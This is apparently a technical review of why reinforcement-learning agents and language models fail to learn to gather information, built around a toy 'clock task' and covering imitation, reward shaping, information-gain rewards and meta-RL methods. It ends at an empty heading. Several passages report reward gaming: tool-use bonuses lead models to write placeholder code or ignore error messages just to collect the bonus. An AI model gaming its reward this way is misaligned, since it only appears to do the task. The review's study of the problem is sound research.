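In an example from Weihs and colleagues, a student agent learns by imitating a teacher and fails to learn to gather information. The student starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and it can see only a short distance. A sensible policy is to walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, going left in half the episodes and right in the other half. The student can't tell which way the goal is, so it learns to step left or right at random until an end comes into view. If the ends are 10 steps away and the student can see one step ahead, this takes 81 steps on average, while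 walking in one direction would take nine. In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and the student could see. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher saw as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly farther.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, tested a task called TunnelVision, in which an agent crosses a small grid full of obstacles. The teacher sees all the neighbouring cells, while the student sees only the three in front of it and must turn its head to see the others. The teacher always reached the goal and had no need to turn. Students that copied recordings of the teacher succeeded 12% of the time. Students that instead received the teacher's advice on situations they had got into themselves succeeded 15% of the time, so the failure doesn't come from a lack of relevant examples. Imitation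 worked when the students could see what the teacher saw.

Reinforcement learning without any teacher solved TunnelVision every time. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for hitting an obstacle, and a penalty of 0.01 for any step that brought it no closer, including turns. It learned to turn despite the penalty, probably because this task has no equivalent of the quick job: an agent that moves without looking soon crashes, so not looking never earns an acceptable reward. Adding imitation to the reward-based training greatly reduced performance. One method that rewarded the student for agreeing with the teacher lowered its success rate from 100% to zero.

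A teacher can also be too well informed in more realistic settings. In *Racing the Clock*, Meher, He and colleagues (2026) trained navigation models to find as many objects of a given type, such as chairs, as they could in simulated homes. One student learned from an expert that knew where every object was, and another learned from an expert that had to search without knowing what was in the rooms it hadn't entered. The fully informed expert found more objects than the searching expert, but its student found 65.5% of the reachable objects within 2,000 steps, compared with 72.7% for the searching expert's student. The comparison covers only ten test homes, and the experts differed in how they planned as well as in what they knew. Still, it suggests that an expert's own score doesn't reliably predict how well its student will do.

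Language models can acquire the same defect from correct responses. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a model solve mathematics problems with and without seeing the solution, and counted words that tend to accompany doubt, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check". The average fell from 182.5 per response to 8.8 when the model could see the solution. They then trained one copy of the model on 800 correct responses written without the solution, and another on 800 written with it. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the original model scored 54.8, the first copy 51.0 and the second 20.2.

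The responses written with the solution were also only about a seventh as long, so the second copy may have lost other useful reasoning along with expressions of doubt. The shorter length doesn't fully explain the change in style, because words of doubt also became about a third as frequent per word of text.

Designers often train an agent by imitation first and then switch to reinforcement learning. If the teacher knows the time, this can be worse than skipping imitation, because the student begins with x close to zero and the number of updates it needs grows as 1/x. Weihs and colleagues built a task with this property. One door has a combination lock and a reward of 1 behind it. The other doors open freely, but one has a prize worth 2 and the rest have a penalty of 2. The teacher knows where the prize is and never touches the lock. Imitation alone scored −0.59, imitation combined with reinforcement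 learning −0.17, and reinforcement learning alone 0. The agent trained with reinforcement learning alone had learned to avoid the penalties but not to open the lock.

Their own method, ADVISOR, scored 1, the best possible without knowing where the prize is. It trains a second policy to predict the teacher's action from what the student can see. The student imitates the teacher where this prediction is good and learns from reward where it is poor. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of work on language models, gives a similar criterion, that a teacher's extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives when it has to act.

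In the clock task, this criterion separates the two decisions. The student can't predict which job the teacher will take until it reads the clock, so the teacher's example is useless to it before then. Once it has read the clock, it can predict the teacher's choice perfectly, and imitation would bring q close to 1 without the long period of unprofitable practice. The student would still have to learn from its reward that the clock is worth reading, but by then reading would earn nearly 0.75.

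## What changes to the reward do

Designers can also try to fix a shortcut by changing the reward. In the original clock task, reading the clock yields more reward than the quick job only if the agent then picks the right job with a probability q above 0.7. An agent that starts by choosing at random has a q of 0.5.

### A penalty for every step

Many designers subtract a small amount from the reward at each step so that the agent learns more quickly not to waste time. Some still call the result a terminal reward. *GRIDTOPIX* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2021), for example, uses the term whenever the only goal-dependent reward comes at the end, which allows a penalty at every step.

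In the clock task, reading adds one step to the episode, so a penalty of c per step lowers the return from reading by c relative to not reading. Reading then improves the agent's expected return only if q is above 0.7 + 2c. With c = 0.05, that threshold is 0.8, and a policy-gradient learner with step size α needs about 13/α readings to reach it instead of 7.2/α. Its odds of reading fall by a factor of up to 2.3 before they recover, compared with 1.4 without the penalty. If c is above 0.15, never reading becomes the best policy.

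A step penalty makes sense if finishing quickly matters and the agent can end the episode only by succeeding. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm with a reward of −1 per step until it reached a target and stopped. It learned more slowly than an arm rewarded for being close to the target, but after training it reached the target two to three times as fast. The task always gave the arm the target's location and had no equivalent of the quick job. In the clock task, the quick job also ends the episode, so the penalty makes that job more attractive.

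### A bonus for checking

Suppose the agent instead gets a fixed bonus b for reading the clock. Reading is then worthwhile once q exceeds 0.7 − 2b, so a bonus of 0.1 removes the initial disincentive. With a step size of 0.1, the policy-gradient learner that initially reads the clock once in 100 episodes needs about 11,000 updates instead of 31,000 before it usually reads it.

The bonus helps far more if the agent usually takes the quick job. With the bonus, even an agent that takes the long job after only 1% of "enough time" readings earns 0.652 by reading from the start. After roughly 25,000 updates, it takes the long job half the time. The designer can withdraw the bonus at that point, because reading now earns 0.65 without it.

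This works because any bonus above 0.05 exceeds the reward deducted for reading, even if the agent ignores the result. With b = 0.1, an agent that reads and always takes the quick job earns 0.65, and one that uses the reading to choose the better job earns 0.85. At even odds, the best policy is therefore still to read and use the result, but an agent that never tries the long job can't discover this. When the agent already knows the time, the bonus changes the best policy because an unnecessary reading now adds a net 0.05 to the reward, and an agent that could read repeatedly would have no reason to stop.

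Several of these effects have appeared in models that answer questions about images and can use tools to look more closely. *DeepEyesV2* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model to write code that could crop or measure an image. The model gradually stopped writing code when it received no bonus. With a bonus, it wrote working code at first but later settled on a single block per question, usually containing only placeholder comments.

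Giving the bonus only for correct answers does not prevent useless tool calls, since a model that can answer without the tool can still add a call to get the bonus. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used a cropping tool. The bonus increased both the gains from tool calls and the harm they did. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, tried a similar bonus on questions about spatial relations. The share of attempts in which the model zoomed in rose from about 20% to 100%, yet its accuracy was 59.9%, against 59.2% for a model that had nearly stopped zooming. The bonus roughly tripled the number of crops per question, but the model kept cropping much the same parts of the picture.

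*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) found the same gap between using a tool and using it well. A bonus raised a computer-use agent's use of spreadsheet tools from 3% to 33% within 23 training steps, but produced no lasting new successes on 48 held-out tasks. In terms of the clock task, the agent read more often but q did not change. The paper attributes this to the agent's poor understanding of the tool calls, which more suitable training data might fix but a different reward would not.

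A bonus can also shrink as the agent checks more often. *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) set a target rate H for operations such as zooming in, and added a bonus proportional to the shortfall below H. In the clock task, suppose the bonus is 0.5 × (0.3 − x) when the rate of reading, x, is below 0.3. An agent that reads often but chooses at random loses 0.1 per reading, so it reads less until the bonus equals 0.1, at x = 0.1. It keeps practising at that rate until its choices improve. Once it reads more than 30% of the time, the bonus is zero and only the original reward applies.

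Su and colleagues' model behaved much like this. With the bonus, its use of visual operations fell for about 50 training steps, stayed level for about 150, and then rose to 80%. Without the bonus, that use fell from about 55% to zero. The model trained with the bonus scored 2.5 points higher on average across four benchmarks.

Designers can also accidentally discourage checking. In *S1-VL* (2026), one part of the reward gave the full score for tool use to answers that used no tools, and the model learned never to call one. Removing that reward and adding a bonus for at least one call fixed this.

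### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a way to add rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent earns an extra reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent cannot gain extra reward by going in circles, because returning to its starting state takes away whatever potential it gained. Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the original rewards, no other change of this kind preserves the optimal policy in every environment.

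*Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) proposes making the potential depend on the agent's belief. For the clock task, the potential can be the best expected reward from a job at the current belief, before any reading fee. This potential is 0.6 at the start, 1 after "enough time", 0.6 after "too little", and 0 once the episode ends.

| Episode | Added on reading | Added on taking a job | Total added |
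|---|---|---|---|
| No reading | none | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Reading shows enough time | +0.4 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Reading shows too little | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Reading now adds an average of 0.2 to the reward immediately, but the agent loses that gain when it takes a job. The shaping lowers the total of every complete episode by the same 0.6, so the ranking of policies stays the same. An agent that uses readings badly is at the same disadvantage as before, and reading is still worthwhile only if its q is above 0.7. The shaping has no effect on an algorithm that compares each episode's total with the batch average, because the 0.6 cancels out.

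The potential must be zero at the end of each episode. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states this condition for all tasks with finite episodes. If the designer left out the final deduction, the shaping would give the agent an average bonus of 0.2 for reading, even if it ignored the result. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts curiosity bonuses into potential-based form to preserve the best policy. In the clock task, converting the 0.1 bonus this way would bring the threshold back to 0.7, removing the bonus's distortion but also its help to the agent.

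Shaping can still speed up learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped Q-learner whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). The two also choose actions the same way under the usual exploration rules, including epsilon-greedy.

In the clock task, if the estimates would otherwise start at zero, shaping is equivalent to starting all three actions at 0.6 and both jobs after an "enough time" reading at 1. If each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target, the first such reading raises the estimate for reading the clock to 0.64, above the quick job's 0.6. If the agent then takes the quick job, the estimate for that job after an "enough time" reading drops from 1 to 0.955, so the agent tries the long job after the next such reading. It can learn the right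 response within a few readings. The high initial estimates amount to assuming the agent will use the reading well, and it has to try both jobs before it can conclude otherwise.

A potential that is too low can have the opposite effect. Wiewiora notes that initial estimates below the true values can make the time needed to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the task. In deterministic tasks, optimistic estimates keep that growth polynomial.

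Shaping also helps planners that look only a few steps ahead. Eck and colleagues tested this on RockSample, where an agent can inspect rocks, gains 10 for sampling a good one, loses 10 for sampling a bad one, and gains 10 for leaving. Short-sighted planners left as soon as they could. A potential that favoured becoming certain about the rocks before leaving raised their total reward considerably, because these planners count the gain in potential but not the later loss that offsets it.

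However, a potential rewards looking only if it is higher for more certain beliefs. One common choice doesn't meet this condition. It gives each hidden state a potential and averages over the belief, as *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) does for an agent unsure which stage of a task it has reached. In the clock task, if the potential is 1 when there is time and 0.6 when there isn't, and the two are equally likely, the average is 0.8 before the reading. After the reading it is either 1 or 0.6, which still averages 0.8, so the agent gains nothing on average by reading the clock. QMDP leaves out the value of information for the same reason.

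### Paying for information

A fixed bonus is the same however little the agent learns. Information-gain rewards are meant to depend on how much it learns, which recent work on language models measures in several ways.

*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) uses the change in the log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. If the answer in the clock task is whether there is time, reading the clock raises that probability from 0.5 to 1, a gain of ln 2, or about 0.69. *CIGPO* (2026) uses the same measure but takes the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model, so training cannot change how the gain is measured. Both methods need the correct answer during training.

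*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) instead samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and rewards retrieved evidence that makes the answers less varied. This measure doesn't use the correct answer, so it can also reward evidence that makes the model confidently wrong.

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward based on how much an observation affects the agent's next action. It compares the probability of that action given the real observation with its probability when the observation is replaced by "No information found." On average, this reward equals the mutual information between the observation and the next action, a standard measure of how strongly two things are related. An agent that reads the clock and ignores it gets no extra reward. But the extra reward is the same whether the agent always picks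 the right job or always picks the wrong one, so the task reward still has to teach it which job is right.

The table compares these rewards on the clock task. The information-gain rewards have a weight of 0.144, so going from even odds to knowing the answer is worth 0.1. The last two columns show how much the agent gains or loses in each case by reading rather than not reading.

| Reward | q needed for reading to pay | Reading and ignoring the result | Reading when the time is already known |
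|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Penalty of 0.05 per step | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Fixed bonus of 0.1 | 0.50 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.70 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Gain in probability of the answer | 0.50 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Effect on the next action | 0.68 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If the agent is rewarded for how much a reading raises the answer's probability, it no longer has the initial disincentive to take readings, and it gets no reward for uninformative ones. Rewarding it for how much a reading changes its next action also avoids rewarding readings it ignores, but this helps little early in training, when its choices hardly depend on the readings.

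Information can also be relevant but worth less than the reward lost in gathering it. At p = 0.1, a reading carries nearly half as much information as at p = 0.5, but only a fifth of the value. The answer-based reward adds about 0.05 on average for such a reading, which turns a net loss of 0.01 into a gain.

The problem is worse if the reward counts every fact the agent learns. Suppose the clock task also has a display showing a random three-digit number. Reading it resolves ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, of uncertainty. At the same weight of 0.144, this earns a reward of about 1, as much as the long job. Rewards based on the answer give nothing for reading the number. The action-based reward also gives nothing unless the number affects the next action, but a language model could meet that condition by repeating the number in its next message. Kong and colleagues report that in practice the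 high rewards went mostly to steps relevant to the task.

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalizes an agent for any turn that yields only an observation it has already seen. This discourages loops, but any new text counts as new information, so an agent could avoid the penalty by repeatedly checking a clock that shows seconds.

Pursuing information for its own sake can slow a search when the agent's model of its environment is correct, but help when the model is wrong. Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, simulated an insect looking for the source of a smell. From one starting point, a policy that always chose the most informative next move took an average of 75.5 steps more than the shortest route, compared with 39.1 for a nearly optimal policy and 43.8 for one that weighed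 information against distance. But when the air was more turbulent than the insect assumed, the information-seeking policy needed 175 extra steps and the nearly optimal one 349.

Information-gain rewards have improved results in language models. Auzina and colleagues trained models to play Twenty Questions, in which the player identifies a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. Their larger model won 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% for one trained with a standard outcome-based method, and it repeated fewer questions. Weighting the information reward too heavily harmed training. Kong and colleagues report improvements of 14% to 16% over outcome-based methods on tasks such as clarifying a user's request.

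Twenty Questions has no safe option like the quick job, so the result shows that these rewards can teach a model to ask better questions. It is weaker evidence that they can get a model to start asking when it already has an acceptable shortcut. Auzina and colleagues also reward increases in the probability of the answer but ignore decreases. In principle, a model could gain extra reward by becoming less sure and then recovering, although their penalty for extra turns reduces that gain. Potential-based shaping would rule this out.

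### Leaving the reward alone

Designers can also give the agent practice with readings without changing the reward, most simply by making it read the clock in every early episode. With forced readings, the Q-learner from the previous section needs about 540 episodes, instead of about 16,000, to learn to take the long job after an "enough time" reading. Q-learning can use these episodes directly because it estimates an action's value regardless of why the agent took it.

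Forced practice helps the policy-gradient learner less. It reaches q = 0.9 in about 270 episodes if the updates exclude the forced decision to read. Including that decision would train it to avoid reading, because the early results are poor. Once the forcing stops, it still reads in only 1% of episodes, so it needs roughly another 10,000 updates before it usually reads, compared with 31,000 without practice.

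Adding randomness can help with both the decision to read and the choice that follows. Kim, Tan and Kim kept the reward for correct answers unchanged but encouraged more varied outputs whenever the model's choices became too predictable. The model's best accuracy during training was 62.9%, compared with 59.9% with the bonus for zooming, even though it had almost stopped zooming by the end. With the zoom tool removed throughout training, the same encouragement gave only 57.8%. The model therefore seems to have learned something from varied use of the tool that it could later use without zooming. Low use of a tool at the end of training does not in itself show that the model has settled on a shortcut.

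Staged training starts by giving the agent the information with no loss of reward. In the clock task, the designer could display the time in every episode until the agent reliably chose the right job, then hide it and let the agent give up some reward to see it. As with imitation after a reading, the agent would still have to discover that the clock is worth reading.

Jain and colleagues used a related approach for agents that navigate or move furniture in simulated homes. They first trained agents on simplified maps that made the relevant objects explicit, using only terminal rewards, and then trained agents that received camera images to imitate the first agents. On the furniture task, the success rate was 25%, compared with 1% for direct training. The experiment separated learning to see from learning to plan, but it did not test whether agents would choose to look. The imitation gap may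 also arise in the second stage if the map shows things that the camera cannot.

For language models, the first stage usually consists of worked examples of tool use. Hong and colleagues' final model learned from such examples before reinforcement learning, and then kept using tools without a bonus. For the reinforcement-learning stage, they also chose questions that the model could solve with tools but rarely without them. This makes the shortcut of answering without tools less attractive during training, much like lowering the reward for the quick job in the clock task.

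The content of the examples matters too. Su and colleagues included examples in which the model zoomed in on the wrong place, identified the mistake and tried again. Without those examples, the model learned to collect the bonus by attempting visual operations, ignoring the error messages and answering from its first view of the image.

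## Experiments in which the agent must explore before it can earn

The loop that keeps an agent from reading the clock also appears in much larger tasks. The main evidence comes from studies of meta-reinforcement learning published between 2020 and 2024. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related environments, such as mazes with different layouts, instead of a single one as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and then tests it on new ones. Within one maze, the agent's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts only by remembering what it has found. The algorithm updates the parameters between mazes, so over many mazes the agent can learn a general way of investigating a new one. The clock task is a very small version of this, with only two environments, which differ in whether there is time for the long job.

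Three methods recur in these experiments. RL², from 2016, applies a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to a network whose memory lasts from one episode to the next in the same environment. VariBAD adds a second network that learns to predict rewards and observations, and uses that network's internal summary as the agent's belief about the environment. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2020) introduced HyperX, which adds extra rewards for exploring to VariBAD.

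### DREAM: learning to use information before learning to find it

Liu and colleagues gave their agents one episode to explore each new environment and counted only the reward from later episodes. Exploring therefore didn't reduce the agents' reward, but that doesn't remove the loop. In the clock task, if reading the clock doesn't reduce the reward, the probability of choosing the right job needed to make reading worthwhile falls from 0.7 to 0.6. An agent that chooses at random after reading would still get more reward from the quick job. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen, which benefits from finding the ingredients only if it can cook with them, but can learn to cook only if it finds them.

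Their method, DREAM, gets around this by giving every training environment an identifier, such as a number for each kitchen. One policy learns to do the task with the help of the identifier, so it needs no exploration. It doesn't receive the identifier μ directly, but a noisy encoding of it, z. Training adjusts both the policy and the encoding to maximize

expected return − λ · I(z; μ)

where I(z; μ) is the mutual information between the encoding and the identifier, and λ is a weight. The second term is called an information bottleneck. It penalizes z for carrying information about the environment, so z keeps only what raises the return. For the chef, z should record where the ingredients are and leave out the colour of the walls.

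A separate exploration policy learns to discover z without the identifier. A third network, the decoder, estimates the probability of z from what the agent has seen so far. The exploration policy's reward for each step is

log P(z | history after the step) − log P(z | history before the step) − c

where c is a small penalty for using a step. This reward doesn't depend on how well the agent can cook, so exploration can improve while cooking is still poor. In a new kitchen, the agent explores, the decoder estimates z from what it saw, and the first policy uses that estimate.

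In the clock task, the first policy would quickly learn which job to take when told whether there is time, and z would hold only that fact. The exploration policy would then earn a reward for reading the clock but not for reading a display of random numbers, because the bottleneck removes those numbers from z. However, DREAM has no mechanism for comparing the value of a reading with its fee. If time is short in only 5% of episodes, reading the clock is worth less than the 0.05 fee, but DREAM would still read it unless c happened to be large enough to prevent it.

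Liu and colleagues use a small example to measure how much the loop slows learning. There are A possible actions and, in the simplest version, A equally likely environments. Only one action in the exploration episode reveals which environment the agent is in. In the next episode, only one action earns a reward of 1, and that action is different in each environment.

Suppose A is 8 and the agent acts at random during training. RL² learns the value of the revealing action from the reward that follows it. It is guaranteed to prefer that action permanently only after it has tried the right response at least once for each of the eight identities revealed. The chance that a trial combines a given environment, the revealing action and the right response is 1 in 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, so covering all eight environments takes about 1,390 trials on average. DREAM only has to learn which exploration action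 identifies the environment. It is guaranteed to have learned this once it has tried the revealing action once and every other action in two different environments, which takes about 36 trials.

If revealing the environment and earning the reward each take a particular sequence of two actions, there are 64 possible sequences and 64 environments. RL² needs about 1.2 million trials and DREAM about 440. Liu and colleagues prove that, for sequences of length H with A available actions, RL² needs more trials than DREAM by a factor of at least the order of Aᴴ times the number of environments, so the gap grows exponentially with H. The proof assumes purely random exploration. In their simulations, less random exploration made RL² slower and DREAM faster.

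Other experiments tested DREAM with neural networks. In one grid world, an agent has 20 steps to reach one of four goals and loses 0.1 per step until it gets there. Four coloured buses each go close to a different goal, but their destinations change from one environment to the next. DREAM rode three buses in the exploration episode and worked out the fourth destination by elimination. Without the bottleneck, it also tried some grey buses that never help, and ran out of time. E-RL², a version of RL² that ignores rewards from the exploration episode, explored so little that it walked to the goal every time and earned no more than an agent with no exploration episode.

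In another version, a map shows where all the buses go. DREAM learned to visit the map, while E-RL² again walked. Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, also fails here, even with perfect beliefs. It picks an environment at random, weighted by the agent's current beliefs, and acts as if that guess were correct. An agent that knew where the buses went would have no reason to visit the map, so Thompson sampling never visits it.

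The most realistic of these tests uses camera images. A sign behind a barrier names a colour, and the agent gets 1 for collecting the object of that colour and −1 for collecting a wrong one. Only DREAM learned to walk around the barrier and read the sign. The other trained agents avoided all the objects and scored about 0. Avoiding them is the best policy for an agent that hasn't read the sign, since guessing among three colours has an expected reward of −1/3, but these agents could have read it.

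DREAM needs identifiers only during training. They don't have to be perfect, since giving each environment in the map task three different identifiers didn't change the final result. But the agent has to encounter the same environment often enough to learn what its identifier implies. Norman and Clune point out that this is a problem if every training environment is unique, and that DREAM can't apply what it learned from easy environments to a harder one when it first encounters it in training.

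### First-Explore: when exploring lowers the reward

Norman and Clune studied agents whose rewards count from the first episode. They argue that training fails in environments that meet two conditions:

- the best policy includes exploratory actions that give up immediate reward
- those actions pay off only if the agent then uses what it learned reliably enough

The clock task meets both conditions, and their four-step account of the failure describes the same loop. An untrained agent uses information badly, so exploring lowers its reward. Training then makes exploring rarer, and the agent never gets the practice it needs.

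First-Explore trains two policies that share most of one network. The explore policy runs several episodes in an environment. After each one, the exploit policy uses everything the explore policy has seen to try to earn as much reward as it can in a single episode. The exploit policy learns to imitate its own episodes that match or beat its best earlier result in that environment. The explore policy learns to imitate its own episodes that were followed by a new best result from the exploit policy. The explore policy's own rewards don't affect its training, so an action doesn't become rarer because it lowers those rewards.

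After training, Norman and Clune test different numbers of exploratory episodes and keep the number with the highest total reward. Choosing by total reward lets First-Explore, unlike DREAM, take into account the reward lost while exploring.

The tests of First-Explore against the earlier methods used three kinds of environment. The first is a slot machine with ten arms and 100 pulls. One arm always pays 0.5. The average payouts of the others come from a bell curve centred on 0, so a typical arm is worse than the safe one, but the best of the nine averages about 1.5. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull the safe arm every time, for a total of 50. First-Explore spent about ten pulls trying arms and then mostly pulled the best one it had found. It averaged 127.7, slightly better than the 123.3 of Thompson sampling, which suits this problem because pulling an arm both tests it and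 earns from it.

In the second environment, Dark Treasure Rooms, an agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid containing eight hidden objects and can see only its own coordinates. It has ten episodes of nine steps each in the same room. Each object is worth between −4 and 2, with an average of −1. One in three is positive, and these are worth 1 on average. If the agent returns n times to each positive object, finding a new object is worth −1 + n/3 on average. Exploration therefore increases expected reward only if n is greater than three, and RL² and VariBAD learned to stand almost still.

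The third, Ray Maze, has three visible targets, each with a 30% chance of being worth 1 and otherwise worth −1. The agent has four episodes and can collect one target in each. An agent that visits an unknown target loses 0.4 on average but gains an expected 0.3 in every remaining episode, so the visit is worthwhile in the first two episodes. The best possible average total is 0.64. RL² and VariBAD learned to turn on the spot and earned a total of 0.

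| Environment | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine, safe arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Slot machine, safe arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Treasure rooms, objects worth −4 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure rooms, objects worth 0 to 2 (six episodes) | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Ray Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

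The two slot machines are identical except for the safe arm. When that arm pays nothing, RL² more than doubles its total, even though the machine is strictly worse. Sparse rewards can't explain why RL² fails in the first version, because the safe arm there pays on every pull, making rewards more frequent. The difference is that an unknown arm pays 0.5 less on average than the safe arm in the first version, and the same in the second. The treasure rooms show the same pattern, even when the expected loss from exploring is mild. When Norman and Clune changed the lowest value from −4 to about −2.8, exploring needed only slightly more than one successful return to make up for its losses, yet none of the three older methods averaged more than 0.8, compared with 4.4 for First-Explore.

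First-Explore's lead is harder to interpret. It uses a different network and training procedure from the other methods, and it also beats them where exploring doesn't require giving up reward. On the slot machine, it leads RL² by about 10 points when the safe arm gives no reward and by about 72 when it gives 0.5, so most of the second gap probably comes from the reward that exploring gives up. Norman and Clune also don't claim that their method learns quickly. They trained it on the treasure rooms for 50 hours and the other methods for 10, by which time the others had stopped making real progress.

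First-Explore has two other weaknesses. It scores each exploratory episode only by the exploit episode that follows, so it can miss exploration that helps only later. Norman and Clune give the example of someone who has four days to explore a plain, starting from the centre each morning. Walking in a spiral and covering one quarter of the plain are equally good on the first day, but after a spiral the person must cross old ground on the other three. The method can also be unsafe, because penalties for dangerous actions have little effect on the explore policy.

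### Why HyperX's bonuses don't prevent the failure

HyperX gives an agent two bonuses for exploring. The first is for new combinations of the agent's situation and its belief, so a familiar place counts as new again after the agent has learned something important. The second is for situations in which the belief network still makes poor predictions. Both bonuses fade to zero during training so that the finished agent maximizes only the real reward.

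Zintgraf and colleagues showed that HyperX can learn to accept a higher penalty to gather information. In their Treasure Mountain task, an agent has to find a treasure somewhere on a circle of tall grass. It can walk around the circle until it finds the treasure, or climb a mountain in the middle, which carries a higher penalty per step but reveals the treasure's coordinates. HyperX learned to climb in all ten training runs, while VariBAD and RL² always searched the grass. With only the bonus for new combinations, HyperX also searched the grass, because the bonus ran out before its beliefs contained any useful information. With only the prediction bonus, it learned to climb about 70% of the time.

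Another experiment used a simulated running robot that has to find out whether to run forwards or backwards. It gets no reward until it has gone a fair distance in the right direction, and it is penalised slightly for effort. Six earlier methods scored between −1.1 and −0.1, while HyperX scored 819.6. An agent that was always given the correct belief given its observations so far scored −3.0 without a bonus and 824 with the bonus for new combinations, so drawing the right conclusions from observations was not enough to make it seek out the informative ones.

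In these tasks, the bonuses keep the agent exploring until it has learned to use what it finds. Exploring then gains more reward than it loses, so the bonuses can safely disappear. In the deceptive treasure rooms, HyperX moved around more than RL² or VariBAD, but mostly over ground it had already covered, and it didn't learn to return reliably to good objects. Once the bonuses had faded, it learned from the ordinary reward to stand still. Norman and Clune repeated the experiment with a tenth of the training and with ten times as much. The bonuses faded over the whole run in each case, so longer training only postponed the same result.

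The difference probably comes from how hard the information is to use. The mountain displays the treasure's exact coordinates, whereas an agent in the treasure rooms has to remember several objects and plan a route that avoids the bad ones.

### The T-maze: remembering a sign and going to read it

An agent that fails to use information may have forgotten it or never collected it. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, designed two mazes to separate these problems. Each has a long corridor that ends in a junction with two possible goals, and a sign at the other end shows which goal is correct. The agent starts at the sign in the Passive T-Maze, but in the Active T-Maze it starts one step to the right and has to walk left to read the sign.

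The final reward is 1 for the correct goal and 0 for the wrong one. The agent also receives a small penalty for each step it is behind schedule on its way to the junction, but the schedule in the Active T-Maze leaves time to visit the sign. An agent that reads and remembers the sign earns 1, while one that guesses earns 0.5 on average, so the information adds 0.5 to the expected reward without incurring a penalty.

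Both mazes require the agent to remember the sign for almost the whole episode. They differ in credit assignment length, which Ni and colleagues define as the number of steps before the best action has earned more than the alternatives. This length is one step in the Passive T-Maze, because any wrong step in the corridor brings an immediate penalty. In the Active T-Maze it is the length of the episode, because the step towards the sign does not affect the reward until the agent chooses a goal.

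Mila's *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, a plain-language summary of the work, compares two people opening safes. Alice uses a passcode she set a month ago, which requires a long memory. Bob uses a key that he picked up a month ago and has been able to see ever since. He has nothing to remember, but the reward for picking it up comes a month later.

Ni and colleagues trained agents with two kinds of memory: a transformer, the network type used in language models, and an LSTM, an older recurrent design. In the Passive T-Maze, transformers succeeded in episodes of 1,500 steps, while LSTMs did worse than guessing in episodes of 250. In the Active T-Maze, both failed at 250 steps. The transformers could remember a sign for six times as long as this maze required, and they reached the junction, but they didn't learn to take one step to the left, which they could do without penalty. Larger transformers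 did better in episodes of up to about 100 steps but not in longer ones.

Ni and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is connecting a reward with an action taken long before. The loop from the clock task may also contribute. An agent in the Passive T-Maze sees the sign in every episode and so constantly practices using it, whereas an agent in the Active T-Maze practices only when it happens to step left. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but researchers could do so by starting the agent at the sign until it uses the sign reliably, and then moving the starting point one step to the right.

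Memory also affects whether looking is worthwhile. *More Than Irrational* (2025) simulated agents in a similar maze where reaching the goal later reduces the reward. An agent with perfect memory looked at the sign once and went straight to the correct goal. One with a 70% chance of losing its memory went back to check the sign when it appeared to have forgotten it. An agent with no memory guessed without looking, which was the right choice because it would have forgotten the sign before reaching the goal. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) trained agents to choose which observations to keep, and in Active T-Mazes they soon earned as much as agents with a memory window of the ideal length.

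*MATE* (2026) makes the Active T-Maze harder by placing a false sign at the starting point, which misleads an agent that trusts the first thing it sees. It also makes the maze easier by blocking the first move towards the junction, so the agent can't begin by heading straight for the goals. Success in this version is therefore weaker evidence that an agent would go to the true sign when the direct route is open.

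### When ordinary reward is enough

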